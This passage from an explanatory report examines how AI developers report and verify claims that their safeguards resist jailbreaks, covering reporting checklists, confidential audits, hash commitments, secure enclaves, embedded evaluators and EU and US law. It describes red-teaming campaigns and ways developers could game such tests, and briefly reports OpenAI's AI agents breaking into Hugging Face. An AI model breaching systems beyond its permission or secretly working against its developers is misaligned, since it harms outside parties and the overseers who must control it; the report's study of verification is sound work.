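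*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for public reporting in a neighboring area, tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and leaves out red teaming, but many of the items would suit a jailbreak test. Under the checklist, developers report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how well automated graders agree with people. They also report what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote that down in advance.

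In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give details too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. A developer therefore doesn't get credit under STREAM for a sensitive item it just leaves out.

STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a weak test perfectly. That is a problem if companies use high scores to advertise their safety, but a complete report would still give readers the facts they need to see that the test was weak.

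In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No report gave a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have refuted its conclusions.

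A detail of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it used, but a reader would have needed to know that it might be too easy to reveal a difference between the models. Similarly, two safeguards can look equally strong if the attackers are too weak to break either.

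### Making the claim fit the evidence

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so a standard needs a rule for what a developer may claim when withholding it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose one for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, when readers should expect the opposite.

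Under their proposal, authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim in the paper, its scope, the evidence someone would need to evaluate it, and how much of that evidence the authors will disclose. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Full empirical support |
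| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only |

Authors who can't show their evidence even in confidence could still mention the result, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that its release is justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling the claim".

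The January 2026 claim by Cunningham and colleagues shows how the rule would work. They report a result, that no attack answered all eight questions in over 1,700 hours, and conclude that the system offers "strong protection", which is a judgment that the safeguard is good. If Anthropic let a confidential panel examine the questions, rubrics and transcripts, the authors could make both statements, with whatever qualifications the panel required. If Anthropic showed these materials to nobody, the authors could report the 1,700 hours as background but would have to drop the judgment.

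The rule has a loophole, because it exempts numbers that authors don't use to argue that a model is safe. A company could publish the 1,700-hour figure, say nothing about protection, and let readers conclude that the model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly close the loophole by applying the rule to every paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever the paper concludes. A jailbreak test might still be exempt, because it measures the safeguard rather than the ability.

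Each claim would also need a scope statement specifying which system the developer tested, in what setting, with which components switched on, and with what uncertainty. The paper's worked example shows why this is useful. It describes an invented study whose title attributes a model's staying below a danger threshold for weapons to refusal training. According to the scope statement, the testers had relaxed the model's refusals and turned off its other safeguards. A good result would then show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but not whether refusal training works.

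The invented review panel still finds the claim adequately supported within its scope. That is reasonable for the narrow statement that the model stays below the threshold, but the title makes a broader claim. The panel raises other caveats, including that the automated grader's judgments differed from people's on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample and that the authors hadn't allowed for this in their threshold calculation.

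Vishwarupe and colleagues expect some companies to object that strict rules will drive them to publish elsewhere. They reply that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim. That reply is fair for a large company, but a small one might lack the staff to prepare the material.

### Who has adopted these proposals?

There is little evidence that any developer has adopted one of these standards in full. The AI Security Institute consulted developers about its principles, but its announcement doesn't name any that agreed to follow them. The three reports that Reed and colleagues assessed came out before STREAM did, so their scores show what companies were already doing. Vishwarupe and colleagues' plan would begin with additions to NeurIPS's author checklist, which the conference would have to approve. Even then, the rules would cover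 only conference papers, not the system cards and launch announcements that companies publish themselves.

Developers do follow parts of the proposals. Anthropic grades jailbroken answers against those of an unguarded model, and OpenAI has tested GPT-5.6 without its production classifiers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic promised in its April 2026 safety policy to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to provide private versions to outside reviewers, much as in the controlled tier. They add that important sections of the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, were still redacted.

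Outside testers have disclosed more. MLCommons publishes its design and reserves its attacks for auditors. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its leaderboard report, on request, to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Both organizations have less to lose than a developer if readers find fault with a result.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, announces a model with this sentence:

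> Corvane 3 has our most robust biology safeguards yet, and in over 2,000 hours of expert red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

A checkable version might read:

> From March 2 to April 10, 24 outside testers attacked Corvane 3 (model build 3.0.2, safeguard build 17) through the API that customers use. They spent 2,100 logged hours and made 160,000 attempts, using attacks from all eight categories in a public classification. Nine of the testers had already broken another company's safeguards. Before the test, we defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to at least eight of ten secret questions about biological weapons, each with at least half the points on a fixed rubric. An automated grader marked the answers. On 400 answers from our previous model that people also marked, it missed 12% of the successes and marked 2% of the failures as successes. Nobody found a universal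 jailbreak, and the best attack answered six questions. In 500 hours, the same testers found three universal jailbreaks in safeguard build 12, which protected our previous model. This was our third campaign on these safeguards. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first two, and we changed the safeguards after each campaign. On April 20, we stopped blocking some questions about vaccine production, and we have not repeated the test since. We conclude that build 17 is harder for testers like these to break than build 12. We estimate that a similar group has at most a 25% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in another 200 hours.

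The new version is less than a page long and doesn't describe any attacks. It also drops the phrase "most robust yet", because Corvane compared build 17 with only one earlier build.

The 25% comes from the rule of three. With no successes in 2,100 hours, the testers' true rate could plausibly be as high as three per 2,100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a success in 200 hours is 1 − e^(−3 × 200/2,100), or about 25%. At the rate they achieved against build 12, it would be about 70%. The 25% is somewhat optimistic, because Corvane stopped testing after a campaign that went well and the grader may have missed a success. Corvane disclosed both points, so readers can take them into account.

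Outsiders could also show that the estimate is wrong. If four similar groups each spent 200 hours on build 17 and three of them found a universal jailbreak, Corvane would have trouble defending its figure, because that many successes would occur only about 5% of the time if each group's chance were 25%. The groups would need access to build 17 as it was before April 20, and someone would have to run their attacks on the ten secret questions.

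## Can a test be verified while the attacks stay secret?

Corvane, the invented company, could give testers or an auditor its old build and its ten secret questions without publishing either. Outsiders could verify much of a real developer's claim this way, but each method checks a different part of it. Showing that a developer reported its test honestly is much easier than showing that its attacks were good.

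### Attacking the product directly

Outside testers can use their own attacks instead of the developer's. They can run these attacks on the version of the product that customers use, then publish how much effort they spent, what they counted as success and what the results were, while keeping the working prompts private.

Outsiders need more than an ordinary account to test a model's robustness well. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend at least API access with generous rate limits. Even the lightest audit they propose lets testers try several versions of a model and switch its safety classifiers on and off. With the classifiers off, testers can check whether the model can do the forbidden tasks at all.

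Testers also need protection from account bans, because probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Some companies promise not to punish good-faith security research, but this safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for testers who follow established good practice.

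Testers who are immune from bans may get more tries than a criminal would. They could record when the usual rules would have closed their account, and report both what they had achieved by then and their final result.

The safeguard has to stay the same throughout the test, and the result applies only to that version. A developer can leave the model unchanged but relax a filter, replace a classifier or change which requests go to which model, and any of these can make an earlier finding wrong. Brundage and colleagues call this danger "configuration drift". Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Claude Fable 5 three weeks after launch. A jailbreak that worked on launch day might have stopped working by then, and a team that found no jailbreak on launch day would know nothing about any gap in the new classifier.

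Developers could keep old builds available to testers and let them rerun saved attacks after each change. A rerun would show whether an old attack had started working again, but not whether a new one had become possible. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

The developer can also see whatever testers send through its API, so it could block a promising attack before they finish developing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic says that outside evaluations use "zero-data-retention settings", which prevent it from storing the content, but testers have to trust that these settings work.

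The developer's secret questions are less of an obstacle, because the developer can share them with outside testers in confidence, as OpenAI did with AISI for GPT-5.5. The testers can then judge the safeguards by the developer's own standard.

None of this checks the developer's account of its own test, which may be accurate even if outsiders go on to break the safeguard.

### Reading the logs in confidence

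Someone has to see the records to check that account. In a confidential log audit, the developer shows an auditor the questions, the rubrics, the list of campaigns, and the transcript and grade of every attempt. The auditor recounts the attempts, regrades some of them, and publishes a statement on whether the claim matches the records.

How much the auditor finds depends on which transcripts they read. The January 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues had about 198,000 attempts. If an auditor regrades 100 of them at random and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/100, or 3%, on the share of wrong grades. The automated grader could therefore still have marked up to about 5,900 successful answers as failures.

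Reading more transcripts helps, but slowly. If the auditor reads 3,000 and finds no errors, the bound falls to 0.1%, which still allows about 200 missed successes. A universal jailbreak might leave only eight successful transcripts in the log, one for each question. A random sample of 100 has about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 62,000.

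The auditor should therefore also read the transcripts most likely to contain a success that the grader missed. These include attempts that scored just below the pass mark, unusually detailed answers, and attempts that the attacker reported as successful but the grader rejected. If the log contains 20 missed successes and 18 are among the 2,000 most suspicious transcripts, an auditor who reads those 2,000 carefully can find all 18. A random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.2 on average. But a targeted search gives no estimate of how many successes remain in the other transcripts, so the auditor still needs a random sample of those.

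Regrading can't reveal a bad success criterion if the auditor has to use the developer's rubric, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria.

The log may also be incomplete. An auditor could regrade one campaign correctly and never learn that the developer ran four others. To look for missing campaigns, the auditor could compare the log with bounty payments and contractors' invoices, and interview the staff. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

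They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The table applies these levels to a jailbreak test, with their rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could find | What an auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some private documents | Safeguards that fail under standard attacks | Differences between the documents and what staff really did | $300,000–$600,000 |
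| 2: moderate | Months; samples of test logs, staff interviews, and the ability to remove every safeguard | Tests that staff didn't run as described, or a selection of only the favorable results | Problems in records outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; every model, record and relevant decision | Most concealment, and changes that make an earlier finding invalid | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
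| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An audit of the January 2026 claim would need level 2, because level 1 auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. Level 1 audits were already possible in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that they expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026. They thought that with significant investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits and has begun testing models itself.

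Outsiders have already done something similar at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how three researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their report. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded arguably the most important question, how the behavior arose during training. A developer could restrict a jailbreak audit in the same way by opening the records of one campaign but not the list of all campaigns.

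An outside reviewer can also disagree with a developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review didn't concern jailbreaks, but a log auditor would need to be able to give the same kind of verdict.

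An auditor who reads successful jailbreaks holds dangerous material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit how many METR staff know each secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and that the material be divided among several auditors.

### Committing to the test in advance

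An auditor who arrives after the test may not be able to tell whether the developer changed the pass mark once it saw the results. A cryptographic commitment solves this cheaply:

1. Before the test, the developer puts its attacks, questions, rubrics, success criterion and planned effort into one file, along with a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a standard program that produces a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. If anyone changes a single comma, the hash changes completely. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or create a different file with the same one.
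3. It publishes the hash, so that everyone can see the date.
4. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what is in the file and checking their guess against the hash.

A matching hash proves that the file existed on that date and hasn't changed since, but not that the attacks were strong. A developer could commit to 500 weak attacks and truthfully report that they all failed. It could also run the test privately first, then commit only to the attacks that failed.

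A developer could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten different plans and revealing only the plan that went best. A public register of commitments would prevent this if developers had to open every registered file to an auditor, but they could still rehearse in secret.

Commitments work best for a fixed set of attacks, such as the 1,500 in FAR.AI's leaderboard. In a bounty, people invent attacks as they go, so the developer can commit only to the rules beforehand. It can then publish a hash of each day's transcripts during the bounty. If an auditor later asks for a random transcript, the developer can't replace it with a more flattering version, because the hash would no longer match.

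The auditor doesn't need the whole log to check this. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing each transcript, then hashing the results together in pairs, round after round, until one hash remains. To confirm that a transcript is in a log of 198,000, the auditor needs only that transcript, the final hash and 18 other hashes. But the developer writes the log, so this method can't reveal an attempt the developer never recorded.

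### Running the test in sealed hardware

A developer and a tester who don't trust each other can run a test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that encrypts data in memory so that neither they nor the computer's owner can read it. The enclave also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software is running.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report what they believe is the first test of this kind to protect both a company's advanced private model and another organization's private questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The procedure works as follows:

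1. One side starts the enclave. It gains the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the results with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its prompts, both encrypted, along with the code each side needs. Either side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
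4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

A developer could use the same procedure to back up a score from its own secret attacks. It would put the attacks, the model and the safeguards into the enclave, and the attestation could show that the score came from that exact combination. If the developer had published a hash of the attacks beforehand, outsiders would also know that it hadn't swapped them for easier ones.

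In the pilot, AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score for the model. The pilot showed that the procedure can work, but the public learned nothing new about how safe Gemini is.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. Trask and colleagues couldn't run Gemini using only open-source components without a major engineering effort, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

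An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it needed protection from. A more convincing test would use another company's cloud.

Trask and colleagues estimated the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on figures from the chip maker NVIDIA rather than measurements from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The pilot needed only one graphics processor, while the largest models need many, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to large clusters. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and AISI tried an earlier version of the method with GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for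 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both were public, so the 2024 trial had no real secrets to protect.

A sealed test is also only as realistic as what the developer puts into the enclave. Trask and colleagues describe loading Gemini and the software that runs it, but no separate classifiers. To test a closed safeguard, the developer would have to include the classifiers and the rules that send suspicious requests from one to another. The pilot used fixed prompts. A program that adapts its attacks to the model's refusals could also run inside an enclave, but human red-teamers would need to see the model's answers, which makes the result harder to seal.

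An attested score doesn't show that customers are using the version that earned it. The prototype that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe in *Attestable Audits* lets users verify that they are talking to a model that complies with the audit. Some commercial services already have part of what this requires. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) are approved. If a developer added its classifier versions and thresholds to such a list, perhaps as hashes, customers could tell when a test result no longer applied.

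Sealed hardware could help with log audits too. *Auditor in a box* proposes running a trusted language model in an enclave to repeatedly check a company's internal practices. Such a model could grade all 198,000 transcripts instead of 100 and release only the totals. But it would make mistakes, and the attackers wrote many of those transcripts to fool language models.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the hardware, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. The developer would publish hashes of the model and the test, then prove that the model and test matching those hashes produced a certain score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model or the test. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which makes it impractical for a long test of a very large model. As with an attestation, the proof could also be valid even if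 the test was weak.

### What government institutes and embedded evaluators can check

Government institutes have the most experience testing safeguards confidentially. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from company staff. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the partners can test them independently. That could prevent a repeat of the GPT-5.5 case, in which AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix.

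However, the developer is often the public's only source for what an institute found. For example, Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US government's testing center, had praised Fable 5's safeguards, but didn't say how long the researchers had spent attacking them or what would have counted as a success.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with talks over the terms, who said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but said it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

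On October 15, Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

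METR might therefore be able to check a jailbreak claim against the original transcripts and find out how many campaigns Anthropic ran. It can't see customer data, so it probably can't look for jailbreaks that real users found. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate only a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. On these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favorable report from this tier is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one.

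OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will analyze models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

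ITPro's account of the program doesn't mention anyone testing whether users can jailbreak the product, so for now the program may do little to verify OpenAI's claims about jailbreak robustness.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they lack the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence.

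### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to gain admission to a bounty program and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the submission against a rubric the researcher can't see, and the researcher can't discuss the finding without the company's consent. At Anthropic, that restriction applies even after the company has fixed the problem.

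Under these agreements, a bounty hunter may know that a published claim is misleading but be unable to contradict it, so public silence is weaker evidence that the claim is accurate. The bounty hunter may also be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program doesn't pay, so a skilled researcher has less reason to spend weeks on a difficult attack.

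Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so both have had to use the reporting system they describe.

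They propose confidentiality agreements that cover harmful answers and full prompts but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, coordinating fixes between researchers and companies. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same center. The tool will work only if developers respond to the reports.

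The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Outsiders could use these records to check some claims without seeing the attacks. One such claim is Anthropic's 2025 forecast of how rarely publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available.

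## What does the law require of developers who make such claims?

Several of the main AI safety laws in the European Union and the United States require developers to document their tests or publish a summary of the results, but none requires them to tell the public which attacks they tried on a safeguard, how much effort the attackers spent, or what counted as success. Laws against false or misleading claims could matter more, because a regulator enforcing them can demand the private records behind a claim.

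### The EU: evidence for the regulator

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models adversarially and document the results, the criteria and metrics behind them, and any red teaming by staff or outsiders. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

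A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, covers safeguards in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking and to examining how someone could get around them. They send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

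The AI Office can therefore find out what "no universal jailbreak" meant in a particular test. But the code sets no minimum standard for jailbreak resistance, so the developer first decides what "sufficiently robust" means. The public may see very little, because signatories have to publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

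The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, through the API or with access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It could use this power to attack a safeguard directly instead of relying on the developer's documents.

### California and New York: a summary for the public

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish these in a system card.

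For Corvane, the invented company, a summary like this would plausibly be enough:

> We assessed Corvane 3 for catastrophic risk under our framework. An outside firm helped red-team our biology safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and we judged the remaining risk acceptable.

It covers an assessment, a result and the role of outsiders, but does not specify the attacks, budget or success criterion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 discloses far more.

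A developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years. This rule applies only to information the developer put in the document, so if a summary never mentioned the number of attackers, the developer has nothing to redact.

The law also covers only jailbreaks that pose a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons can qualify. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The report that led to the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 described people using the model to find software flaws, which seems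 closer to assisted hacking than to an autonomous attack.

The law also exempts risks from information that is already publicly available, but only if someone could get that information from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's argument that other AI models could find the same flaws would therefore not be enough for this exemption.

The legislature found in the law's preamble that developers' voluntary reporting wasn't consistent enough, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardizes the topics of the reports but not the tests, so two developers can comply while using very different definitions of a jailbreak.

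New York came closer to requiring tests that others could check. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. The public wouldn't necessarily have seen these records, but an investigator could have used them to repeat a test.

That text never took effect. A New York State Senate bill repealed the act and replaced it with a new version. The governor signed the bill on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment was meant to align the act more closely with California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier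 AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer's public report must contain, including the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Nothing on this list would help a reader judge a jailbreak test. Large developers have further duties, as they do in California.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copies California's requirements for public summaries and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028.

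The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should at least learn whether the auditor looked at records of jailbreak tests.

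The audit checks whether a developer complied with the law, not how strong its safeguards are, and a developer that promises less in its framework is less likely to break the law. Suppose Corvane promises only that "qualified staff" will red-team each model before release. If two engineers spend an afternoon on it, an auditor might have to conclude that Corvane kept its promise. But if Corvane promises 500 hours of red-teaming by outside experts and a fixed success criterion, the auditor can check both, and Corvane can be fined for falling short.

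The audit could still cover some robustness claims directly. It applies to every requirement in the same section of the act, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, an auditor should therefore check whether a claim such as "nobody found a universal jailbreak" matches the test records. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit more narrowly, as a check of compliance with the act's framework requirements. Auditors who adopt that reading may never compare a launch announcement with the test records.

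The act also leaves part of the conflict of interest in place. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois requires none of the reforms from the Gujarat pollution experiment, such as assigning auditors at random.

### Recognized auditors and voluntary audits

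California signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that companies don't have to use such an organization or be audited to release a model.

The California law creates a way to recognize assessors but doesn't require any assessments, so the claim by the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks" is too strong (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law does give companies a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard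 counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Designated organizations must also report their methods to the state each year, which could reveal how they test safeguards but not how a particular safeguard performed.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. They can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

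The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary audits. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the process.

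The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a weak standard for a jailbreak safeguard, because a classifier can work as its engineers intended and still miss an attack they didn't anticipate. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the accord includes no commitment to publish them.

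Trump called the accord "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In November, Desai criticized a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter standards for auditors. Her question is still fair because the companies can choose their own auditors.

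Mandatory federal audits are only a proposal so far. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license verification organizations and large developers would have to hire them. Separately, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a government task force announced on October 4 has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

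| Law or agreement | When it applies | Must the developer disclose attacks, budget and success criterion? | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluation criteria and a description of the red teaming; the Act doesn't mention the budget | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | The public, in summary |
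| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | The public, in summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | No | The auditor; the public gets summaries and a redacted audit report |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | No | Nobody, unless the developer chooses an audit |
| California AB 1405 | From January 2029 | No | The auditor and the audited company |
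| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No | The auditor and a board committee |

### State bans on misleading safety claims

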